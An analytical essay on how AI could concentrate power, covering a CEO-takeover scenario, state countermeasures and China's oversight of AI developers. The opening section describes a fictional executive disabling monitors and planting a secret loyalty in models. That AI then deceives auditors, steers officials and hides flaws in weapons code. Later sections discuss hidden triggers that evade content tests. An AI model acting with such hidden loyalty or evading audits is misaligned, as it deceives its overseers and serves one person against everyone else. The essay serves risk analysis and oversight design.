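In Project Fortress, executives gain power through the partnership. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Kastner (2025) imagines a chief executive who secures power before the partnership begins. The story uses the timeline of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

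In a scenario set in July 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI copies that write code better than any human. Its chief executive fears that the government will soon nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its models. The executive lacks the skill to plant a secret loyalty in the models and is afraid to ask an engineer, but has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The model helps the executive work out which monitors to disable and which databases to open.

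In August, the executive gets the missing permissions by telling a few compliant employees that the access is for a secret investigation into insider threats. Copies of the model then retrain OpenBrain's AI on corrupted data. The next generation appears to follow the company's rules but serves the chief executive.

Later that year, the president creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, which takes away the chief executive's special access. But the secretly loyal AI talks the committee's more ambitious members out of seizing power for themselves, and it helps persuade the government to give rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals audit OpenBrain's AI with their own, which is too weak to find anything. The Pentagon asks it to design software for autonomous weapons and misses the flaws hidden in the code. Eventually the chief executive rules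 from behind the president, as the shoguns ruled from behind Japan's emperors.

Officials in this story gain legal authority within months, but the control gap never closes because they cannot direct the systems. The chief executive builds loyalty into the systems at Stage 2 but gains unchecked power only at Stage 3, so it is hard to say when the risk peaks.

Kastner states four assumptions: developers can give AI the goals they intend, other people cannot reliably check those goals, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive is power-hungry. Kastner acknowledges that the first two are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the chief executive cannot be sure of its loyalty either. A loyal AI would look the same from outside as one that was using the executive and planned to turn on them later, which might deter anyone who thought it through.

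The project's team estimated a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and the range is wide because there is little evidence to narrow it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kastner's scenario doubted that slightly biased media and small acts of sabotage could raise the odds of success more than tenfold. A tenfold increase would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1 to 100, so the attempt would still almost certainly fail. The commenter also expected the people losing power to notice. Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its nudges to individuals, and that a chief executive starts from a position of power and prestige. The commenter accepted that an AI wildly better than humans at politics would probably succeed. Much of the scenario's plausibility therefore depends on a level of political skill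 that no AI has yet shown.

### Why the state might not simply remove them

A state can use its police and courts to arrest an executive, and it can cancel a contract or withdraw a security clearance. Kastner cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb but lost his clearance after the government no longer needed him and he had started to oppose nuclear proliferation. Davidson told AXRP that a government could, if it tried, use its monopoly on force and its security agencies to gain a lot of control over how companies use their AI. He also thought that if there were a few companies, they might struggle to refuse the executive branch's demands, presumably because officials could buy from a competitor.

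One reply is that the state would harm itself by acting. Hadshar argued that if a single company had a large lead, only its own models might be powerful enough to vet the systems it sold to the military, and those models would hardly be neutral. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that heads of state had already told OpenAI's Sam Altman repeatedly that they wanted AI companies as dependable partners. He advised them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

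Tax revenue could make the government more dependent on AI companies. Hadshar compared AI revenue with oil revenue, which by her rough figures makes up 30% of state income in democratic Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. In Project Fortress, AI companies provide most federal revenue three years after Apex's breakthrough. Oil states usually own their oil, but the US government would be taxing systems it did not own and might not know how to run.

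Even so, the government's dependence on a company protects the company better than it protects the chief executive. A government that needs Apex's models could replace the chief executive and keep everything else, as it did with the mortgage companies in 2008. Engineers might resign in protest, which would be a serious threat at Stage 1. By Stage 3, AI would do most of their work, so the government could manage without many of them. Automation would therefore weaken the executives' leverage over the government unless the AI was loyal to them.

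The reply therefore holds only if the loyalties also go undetected. Police cannot arrest a plotter nobody suspects, and officials who consult a secretly loyal model may never hear the evidence against the person it serves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that outside audits of small models mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data found it. So inspectors would need access to the company's records before a chief executive could tamper with them.

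Competition would help too. Rival companies could test each other's models, and Davidson suggested that an army could let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut the robot down, so plotters would have to corrupt both AIs.

The reply is strong only if one company is far ahead, inspectors lack comparable AI or good records, and someone has planted a loyalty in the AI before officials gain access. If two or more suppliers stay close in capability, the state can probably remove an executive who defies it. Company leaders would then keep wealth and bargaining power, but not unchecked power. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, but he called the figure "very made up", and it includes coups by presidents as well as by companies.

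Kastner thinks that a government that was concerned enough could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own. The government would need early transparency rules, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, including the chief executive.

Hadshar warned that such oversight could also remove a check on the president. A well-meaning company might plant a hidden loyalty in its systems so that it could switch them off if a government tried to use them to seize power, but auditors might find and delete the loyalty.

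## The view that China's Party leadership is the greatest risk at every stage

Both American forecasts depend on whether executives or officials control the strongest models at a given moment. A third view holds that in China, the Party leadership poses the greatest risk at every stage. The leadership already directs the police, the courts and the army, and developers have no independent legal standing against it, so each advance in AI strengthens it further. On this view, the danger is that AI could make leaders who already hold power impossible to remove, rather than help someone new seize it.

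The Party leaders' power still has limits. Local officials distort or ignore orders from Beijing, citizens protest, and police officers and soldiers must be willing to act against the protesters. Leaders also grow old and die, and rivals inside the Party might remove them before that. People who hold this view expect AI to weaken most of these limits. The leadership would therefore pose the greatest risk in China at every stage, and that risk would peak at Stage 3.

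### Why a Chinese founder is in a weaker position

*Shooting the Suns*, an essay in The Ideas Letter by Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School, describes a sharp divide between those "within the system", who are officials and Party members, and entrepreneurs, who are outside it. Entrepreneurs have more freedom than officials but depend on them for licences and credit. In 2020, the authorities suspended the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the technology company Alibaba. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, then spent about five years out of public view.

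An American founder in Ma's position could have sued the government. In China, the Party also controls the judges and prosecutors. Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024, according to official figures that Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, cite. (Their report comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for it.)

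Ma's case is good evidence that Beijing can stop a founder who has become too prominent, but weaker evidence that it could stop one whose plans it does not know.

### Stage 1: watching the public and the officials

The Party once relied mainly on punishing dissent after it appeared, but Bequelin argues that it now monitors society constantly to catch grievances early. A system called grid management divides neighbourhoods into small blocks, which officials watch through cameras, police databases and residents' committees.

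The most extreme case is Xinjiang, where, by some estimates, the authorities have detained up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people. Police there combined facial recognition, phone tracking and biometric records, and used an algorithm to sort people for imprisonment, indoctrination or surveillance. All of this began before the current generation of AI.

Newer models can analyze far more of the data the state collects. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals from private and state institutions to predict incidents from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and social-service reports. One patent covers a system that alerts police as an incident starts to develop and reviews the footage of any incident it missed. These proposals show what suppliers expect the state to buy, though a patent does not prove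 that police use a system or that it works.

Censorship is more automated. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the work, deleting banned material within seconds. They reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to recognise satire, coded speech and shifts in what is politically sensitive. People also review material in Uyghur and Tibetan, which most commercial models handle poorly. The state is paying for better models in these languages because the market is too small to attract companies.

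New laws add to the demand for AI enforcement. Since mid-2026, Chinese law has forbidden parents from instilling ideas harmful to ethnic unity in their children. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce rules that reach so far into private life.

AI can also reduce the labour the state needs to monitor people abroad. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's disclosure of a suspected Chinese state-aligned operation that used the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, among others.

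The leadership also uses AI to watch its own officials, which may matter as much for entrenchment. The RAND report *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026) finds that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. AI offers a way around this fragmentation by giving the centre a better view of what is happening at lower levels.

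In Shanghai, for example, an AI system recommends to prosecutors whether to bring charges and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case the system recommends charging must explain why and send a form to a superior, so officials who might once have quietly let a case go now have to leave a record of doing so. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow an earlier system's ratings without question, even though it had wrongly marked some people as high risk.

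These systems are vulnerable to false data. Officials whose careers depend on performance targets sometimes manipulate what they report, and a model that summarises false reports will mislead Beijing faster than a clerk could. Mei warns that the push to remove old vulnerabilities with AI may create new ones.

### What the AI-tocracy study measured

The most careful test of whether such technology suppresses unrest predates today's models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese police bought facial recognition and what happened afterwards. They used news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

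They first tested whether unrest leads police to buy more of the technology by tracking each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time. Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. But other changes in a fast-changing city could have increased both protests and purchases, so the researchers repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather could explain, and the result held. Thunder or rain can affect whether people gather, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it gives police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition.

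The researchers then tested whether the purchases helped limit unrest. They measured how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places where police already had a lot of AI, and compared this with places where police had little. Simply comparing levels of unrest would mislead, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble.

The table gives the main estimates. Each describes the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely observations vary.

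| What increased | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unrest | Police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter (0.35 to 0.38 in the weather test) |
| Unrest | Police purchases of cameras rose by 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations (0.56 to 0.60 in the weather test) |
| Police stock of facial recognition | The effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest fell by a quarter |
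| Police stock of facial recognition and cameras together | The effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest fell by half |
| Other agencies' stock of facial recognition | No clear change in the effect of weather |

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs. This is an early sign of what Stage 3 would bring on a much larger scale.

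The evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads police to buy it. The weather is close to random, but the amount of AI each prefecture had was not. The researchers tested whether past unrest or local politicians' career incentives could explain the pattern, and neither did. The estimated one-quarter reduction is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it falls just short of the usual 5% significance level.

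The study also covers only local unrest, so it cannot show whether AI would stop a national uprising or a split in the leadership. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their figures are also no basis for estimating the effect of today's models. Facial recognition identifies people, while a language model can also read their messages, write propaganda and draft charges against them. These abilities could make repression much more effective, but the study did not measure them.

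### Stage 2: faster progress for whoever directs the developers

One reason to doubt that Stage 2 would help the Party is the old belief that dictatorships stifle innovation. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler can keep tight control and stagnate, or loosen it and risk being overthrown. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) argues that China escaped this dilemma by combining firm political control with selective economic openness.

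Beraja and colleagues found that repression can even help the industry. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest were producing about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and companies without contracts did not appear to suffer. Police contracts can bring a company money and large amounts of government data, which it can use to develop other products.

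Automated research could speed up this cycle. Developers would improve their models faster, the security services would get better tools, and government contracts would pay for further work. The leadership could also demand exclusive access to a new model without having to pass a law or win a court case. If it did so quickly, the control gap would be short.

This is nevertheless the weakest part of the argument, because officials who can arrest a founder may not control the founder's models in practice. A Chinese executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model by the same methods as an American one, though at greater personal risk. The view therefore holds only if the state's technical knowledge keeps up with its legal power.

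AI could also help the Party's opponents. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that networks producing cheap, persuasive and apparently human messages could threaten the Party's hold on power. This concern gives the leadership a reason to keep the most capable models from the public, which would widen its advantage over everyone else.

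### Stage 3: repression without many enforcers

The Party still needs people to carry out repression. Chatham House describes a shift from open violence to selective, pre-emptive pressure, with semi-private enforcers doing some of the intimidation so the Party can keep its distance. Some of these enforcers may refuse to act if discontent spreads widely enough. If AI could identify organisers, block their accounts, direct police drones and prepare court papers, the leadership could continue the repression after losing the goodwill of most of its enforcers.

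Automation might also weaken limits on entrenched power that policing cannot remove. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list ageing and death among the past sources of political instability, along with foreign intervention and technological or social changes that favour new values. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests how advanced AI could remove the limit that death imposes. Americans could ask AI versions of the US Constitution's framers what it means, instead of asking the Supreme Court, and treat their answers as final. A Chinese leader could similarly leave behind an AI with authority to decide what the leader would have wanted. This is far more speculative than automated policing, but it would extend entrenchment beyond one lifetime.

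These changes would add to the leadership's power at each stage. In the United States, a state takeover of AI and the automation of the armed forces could each shift power to someone new, whereas in China the same leadership would benefit from both. It would also keep its earlier gains, since the automated police of Stage 3 would use the records collected at Stage 1 to decide whom to watch.

The largest increase would probably come when the leadership no longer needed most of its enforcers, which in China might happen before Stage 2.

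### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) is a prominent statement of this view. It argues that powerful AI may free authoritarian rulers from depending on human enforcers, and calls the prospect of the Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a safe transition to transformative AI.

In the essay's first scenario, the US government tightens its controls on advanced chips, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the government leaves loopholes in the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up for that gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

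To support its case, Anthropic reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had been the first to build such a model, the Party would have had first access to it.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and favours export controls that would hold them back. In the essay, it asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which developers use fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. All these measures would help Anthropic's business, whether or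 not they are good policy. The essay's account of repression in Xinjiang agrees with other researchers' findings, but its forecasts for 2028 are harder to separate from the company's commercial interests.

The essay is mainly about which country leads, which is a different question from whether the Party can entrench itself at home. To control its citizens, the Party needs only a model that they cannot evade, even if it is not the world's best. By October 2024, 89 Chinese judicial bodies were using Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlyTek. An American lead of one or two years would matter a great deal in a military confrontation, but might delay automated repression inside China by only about that long. Chip controls could hinder that repression more than the size of the lead suggests, however, because monitoring more than a billion people with advanced models would take an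 enormous amount of computing power.

Bequelin accepts Anthropic's claim that AI from authoritarian countries will be linked to authoritarianism, but denies that AI from elsewhere is safe. Bequelin points to facial-recognition dragnets by US police and the mining of federal databases, and describes the difference between the United States and China as increasingly "one of proportion rather than kind". The warning about the technology is fair, but Bequelin understates how much American courts and voters can do to stop such uses.

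### Whether a regime already in power gains much

The main objection to this view is that AI adds little to the Party leadership's already great power. Writing about China's courts, Ryan and colleagues described the threats from AI as "of a greater degree, not type". The courts acquit only a few hundred people a year, so AI could hardly make them much more obedient.

The Party has also managed well with simpler methods. It slows access to unwelcome information or buries it under other material. It has never aimed at total censorship, partly because China's scientists and companies need some openness. If risk is judged by how much AI changes, an American president who escaped every check on presidential power would be more concerning than a Party leadership whose power stayed the same.

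A small fall in the yearly chance of losing power can greatly extend a regime's life. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling in any given year. It would last 50 years on average and have a 36% chance of surviving the next 50. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.2%, the chance of surviving any one year would rise only from 98% to 99.8%, which an observer would barely notice. But the regime would now last 500 years on average, and its chance of surviving the next 50 would rise to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why a regime that looks secure today could still gain a great deal from AI.

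Permanent rule would also differ in kind, because nobody could correct its mistakes against the ruler's wishes. Mao Zedong's political campaigns cost tens of millions of lives. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping had turned the country towards markets and science. Mao's death allowed China to change course even though the Party stayed in power. If AI kept one leader's decisions in force indefinitely, even the leader's death would not allow such a change.

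The evidence does not yet show that AI can bring a regime's chance of losing power close to zero. Beraja and colleagues found a reduction in local unrest, which is only one threat to a regime. A lost war or an economic collapse could still turn much of the country against the leadership, including the people who maintain the machines. An AI that spoke for a dead leader would also depend on living officials to keep it running, and ambitious successors would have good reason to switch it off. They might be unable to if the same AI controlled the police and the army.

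## The view that Beijing steers private developers and takes direct control only late

A fourth view holds that China's developers are private firms with real technical freedom. The Party leadership can arrest a founder, but officials do not necessarily decide what the founder's company builds. On this view, Beijing influences developers through state steering, which means using licences, computing power, procurement, standards and Party channels without taking ownership. Officials would take direct control, choosing the managers and deciding what to train, only if steering failed. If they took control late, Chinese founders and engineers would keep some freedom of action at Stage 2.

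### Why Beijing would rather not own a developer

The Cairo Review essay that expects soft nationalization in the United States also gives reasons to expect Beijing to steer developers rather than own them. Beijing can already compel companies to cooperate more easily than Washington can, so it has less to gain from ownership. It could also lose a lot, the essay argues, because leading developers need elite engineers, open research networks, commercial customers and the freedom to try new designs. If a nationalized developer lost its best researchers, or its managers worked mainly to satisfy ministries, it could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

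DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, grew out of a hedge fund rather than a state laboratory. Officials who want more companies like it have reason not to scare off potential founders. Chinese policy documents promise better pay for researchers, easier movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy.

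The same documents call for AI that is "self-reliant and controllable". The essay interprets this as a demand that the state be able to govern the most important systems, whoever owns them. That is plausible, but official slogans are weak evidence that the state will hold off on taking direct control.

### The tools of steering

Model filing gives officials a say before a product reaches the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. It files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, companies had completed this process for 302 services.

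A 2024 technical standard describes the content tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

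The regulator also acts after release. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator sanctioned ByteDance's apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for violating labelling rules. But the 2023 measures do not cover AI that a company develops without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a model that only automates its developer's own research needs no filing under them, however capable it is.

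The Party operates inside private companies. Its constitution requires a Party organization wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to support that organization's activities. In a private firm, the organization has no formal right to run the business, but managers know that it represents authorities who can close the business down. After regulators shut ByteDance's joke-sharing app in 2018, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized and promised to strengthen Party work and increase content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

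State shareholdings can bring influence out of proportion to their size. China's 2017 rules on internet news services provide for "special management shares", which give the state extra rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

The state also holds ordinary shares in AI developers. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese AI. One of those committees, Homeland Security, says that leading Chinese developers keep operating at heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. A company that loses money will need more from its investors, which gives them leverage even if their shares carry no special rights.

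Beijing influences the supply of computing power mainly through plans and instructions rather than a specific statute. According to the Cairo Review, the current five-year plan covers government purchasing and leasing of computing power, as well as national monitoring of its use. The agency that supervises centrally owned companies is pressing them to invest in more computing power. Officials can also restrict supply. In September 2025, the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

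Procurement lets officials influence developers without giving them orders, because a supplier that wants a contract has to meet the buyer's requirements. Civilian bodies buy under the Government Procurement Law and the armed forces under their own rules. In May 2026, the military requested comments on a project that named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All of them had to work on an internal network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Requirements like this favor companies that let customers download their models.

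Beijing can also restrict the movement of people, money and technology. China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from going abroad if their departure might endanger national security. Beijing has extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms, according to a headline carried with The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In June 2026, the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. A catalogue issued under foreign-trade law lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

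### What would make Beijing go further

The Cairo Review essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. One developer or model becomes indispensable while its owners resist state guidance, especially on military, security or social-governance uses.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or a flow of sensitive information that regulators cannot stop.
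3. A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
4. An American or allied developer crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
5. Beijing loses control of computing power because developers rely on foreign data centres, cloud services or investors.

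The essay suggests that the fourth condition may matter most. Beijing also has the least control over it, since it depends on what American companies do. A large American advance could therefore push Beijing to take direct control even if every Chinese founder had cooperated.

Even then, according to the essay, Beijing probably wouldn't begin by confiscating a company. It would probably tighten licensing, place Party officials deeper inside developers, demand access to models, restrict overseas access to them, ration computing power and issue direct instructions. Beijing was already discussing the overseas restrictions in mid-2026, so the boundary between steering and control is blurred. If every measure short of confiscation counted as steering, the view would be almost impossible to disprove. A fairer test of control is whether officials choose a developer's managers or decide what it trains.

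According to the essay, the risk in the United States is that the government intervenes late and improvises. In China, the risk is that state supervision gradually becomes so heavy that it drives away talent and discourages experiments.

There is already an example of the American side of this contrast. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Over-steering by Beijing would be harder to see because no single rule would cause it. Its effects might show up only as fewer start-ups being founded in China and more founders moving theirs abroad.

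### Manus and the limits of a veto

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user. The company moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced at the end of that year that it was buying Manus. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase. The agency hosts the office that reviews foreign investments for national security, under measures in force since 2021.

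The order partly fits the steering view, because Beijing blocked a foreign owner without taking the company for itself. But steering can come late. The agency acted only after the founders had left China and agreed to sell, so licences, Party channels and the hope of state support had not kept them there. The authorities also opened investigations in 2026 into whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws, according to the Straits Times.

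An order to unwind a purchase can return the shares, but Meta's engineers will still have what they learned. The order's main effect may be on other founders, who now know that moving to Singapore does not put a company beyond Beijing's reach. Some may stay and cooperate, while others may leave before they have anything Beijing would call sensitive.

Manus is an imperfect test of Beijing's control over developers because it built its agent largely on models trained by other companies. Meta also announced the sale publicly, so officials had months to study it. They would have no such notice if a founder secretly altered a model.

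### From talks on overseas access to a draft rule

In mid-2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with AI developers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The Straits Times, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One of the three said officials had also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups and treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

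Accounts of the talks differed on how far officials wanted to go. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that they were considering limiting foreign downloads of model weights but would still let foreign customers use the models as a service. At a separate roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

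On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The strictest parts of the draft cover much narrower categories than the models under discussion in the summer. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of agents that serve defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure, and of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

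| Idea under discussion by mid-2026 | Draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limit foreign use of the most advanced models | Exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces |
| Limit foreign downloads of model weights | Offers simplified licences for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public |
| Keep the most sensitive models at home | Bans exports in a few categories tied to sensitive data, defence and government |
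| Restrict who may fund AI start-ups | Does not address funding, which is outside an export catalogue |

Exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day the draft appeared, before anyone could comment on it. Less than a week later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public comment closed on November 15, and the ministries did not appear to have issued final rules by early December.

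This sequence is the best recent evidence for the steering view, because officials consulted the companies and the resulting draft preserved most of the companies' foreign business. But the companies may not have changed officials' minds, since the ministries may have floated severe ideas that they never meant to adopt. Beijing can also impose a duty first and discuss it afterwards, as the immediate registration requirement shows.

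The draft came too late to control some of the technology it was meant to cover. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House committees repeat this finding and note that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power could remove the model's safeguards.

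A few weeks later, China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code and restricting exports of technology for finding software flaws. Foreigners could already download Zhipu's GLM-5.3 by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft exempts public technology, so the new controls would not take back what Zhipu had released.

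Before the release, officials may not have understood what the model could do. Or they may have understood and approved, because Beijing wants the world to build on Chinese models. The House chairs prefer the second explanation and describe open release as a state strategy. If they are right, the case is poor evidence that Zhipu had much freedom. But a government that wanted to promote Chinese models could still have missed the danger in one of them.

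### Conflicting evidence about Zhipu and the military

The Cairo Review essay, published in June 2026, said there was "no evidence" that Chinese developers were deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex. It contrasted them with Anthropic, which it said had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. The House report in November reached a more alarming conclusion about Zhipu.

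According to IANS, the House committees found that people associated with a unit of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The unit's work reportedly includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu had a channel to the unit. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so the meetings could have concerned a joint project, a sale or a security inspection.

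The House report also cites military purchasing notices. In October 2024, the military asked for Zhipu's models to run on an office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that would support development with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. In July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility and asked for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

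These notices show what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. The notices also show little about the developers, because a military buyer can download a public model and run it on its own machines without the developer's help, as American companies do. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

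*Bloomberg: Zhipu-Gründer arbeiteten an KI-Projekt* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says that four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that Britain's MI5 links to Chinese intelligence. This makes contact between the company and the security services more plausible, but does not show what Zhipu does for them now.

Both sides of the dispute have weaknesses. The House chairs want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, and outsiders cannot check their report's classified annex. The Cairo Review essay argues for dialogue with China and came out before the House report, and China's military is so secretive that a lack of public evidence proves little. The essay's claim now looks too strong in Zhipu's case. But "moderate confidence" in a channel is far from proof of deep involvement, and the notices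 do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba worked with the armed forces.

Even proof of close cooperation would not refute the steering view, because a private company can work for an army without losing control of its research, as American defence contractors routinely do. It would matter more if a military unit could use or redirect Zhipu's models before release, because that unit would then have exclusive access to them, possibly without civilian regulators knowing.

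### Controlling a company without knowing its models

To control an AI system in practice, officials must be able to see what it might do, direct it and stop it. Beijing is strongest at stopping, since it can detain managers, close offices and cut off computing power within days. Directing a model would take longer because officials would need engineers who understood it, and many of them work for its developer. Seeing what the model might do in untested situations is harder still.

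Most of the steering tools control the company or limit its resources, and even the content tests reveal only part of a model's behaviour:

| Tool | What officials can learn or control | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Content tests | Answers to the test questions | Behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger |
| Party committee | What staff know and report | Work that a few people do with AI |
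| State-appointed director | Decisions that reach the board | Changes to training that never reach it |
| Computing power | The size of a training run | The goals that the training produces |
| Procurement | Performance in the buyer's trials | Different behaviour after deployment |
| Travel, funding and export limits | Where people, money and technology go | What the people build at home |

The content tests come closest to checking the model itself, but a secretly loyal model could easily pass them by answering as the censors wish. Lamerton and Roger's audits of small models suggest that inspectors would do better to examine the training data. Chinese regulators have a legal advantage here, because the 2023 measures require companies that provide public services to explain the sources and types of their training data when regulators ask, and to give them technical help. But a company could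 leave the incriminating files out of its explanation, and officials would need skilled staff and strong AI of their own to notice.

Official testing is at an early stage. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, in which a model states false things as fact. A model could avoid both problems and still serve the founder of the company that built it. Mills adds that a framework published in September extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models, but this wider coverage does not solve the problem of hidden goals.

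Officials' priorities may also lead them to look for the wrong risks. In September, China's minister of state security listed six major AI risks, beginning with threats to political, institutional and ideological security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes his complaint that hostile forces use AI to fabricate political rumours. A regulator with this concern will be good at finding models that produce forbidden content, but may be much worse at detecting that a model with acceptable output serves the wrong person.

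The military's preference for isolated networks offers only partial protection. A model with no internet connection cannot receive new instructions from its developer, but it keeps any loyalty that someone planted during training. A date, a name or a particular kind of order could trigger that loyalty from inside the network.

Stage 2 would worsen these weaknesses. A Party committee learns about a company from the people who work there, so it would learn less as AI replaced the researchers. The models doing the research might never be released to the public, in which case the 2023 filing rules would not apply to them. A founder, or a few engineers acting without the founder's knowledge, could then alter a model with fewer witnesses than today.

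Chinese founders would still have far less freedom than an American chief executive. China has several developers with comparable models, so officials could replace one company's systems or use a rival's AI to inspect them. A founder under suspicion could not count on a court to keep the police away. At Stage 2, a disloyal founder might realistically gain protection at most, such as a model that warned of an investigation. The founder probably could not gain unchecked power until the police or army depended on the model at Stage 3, and would have to keep the plan hidden until then.

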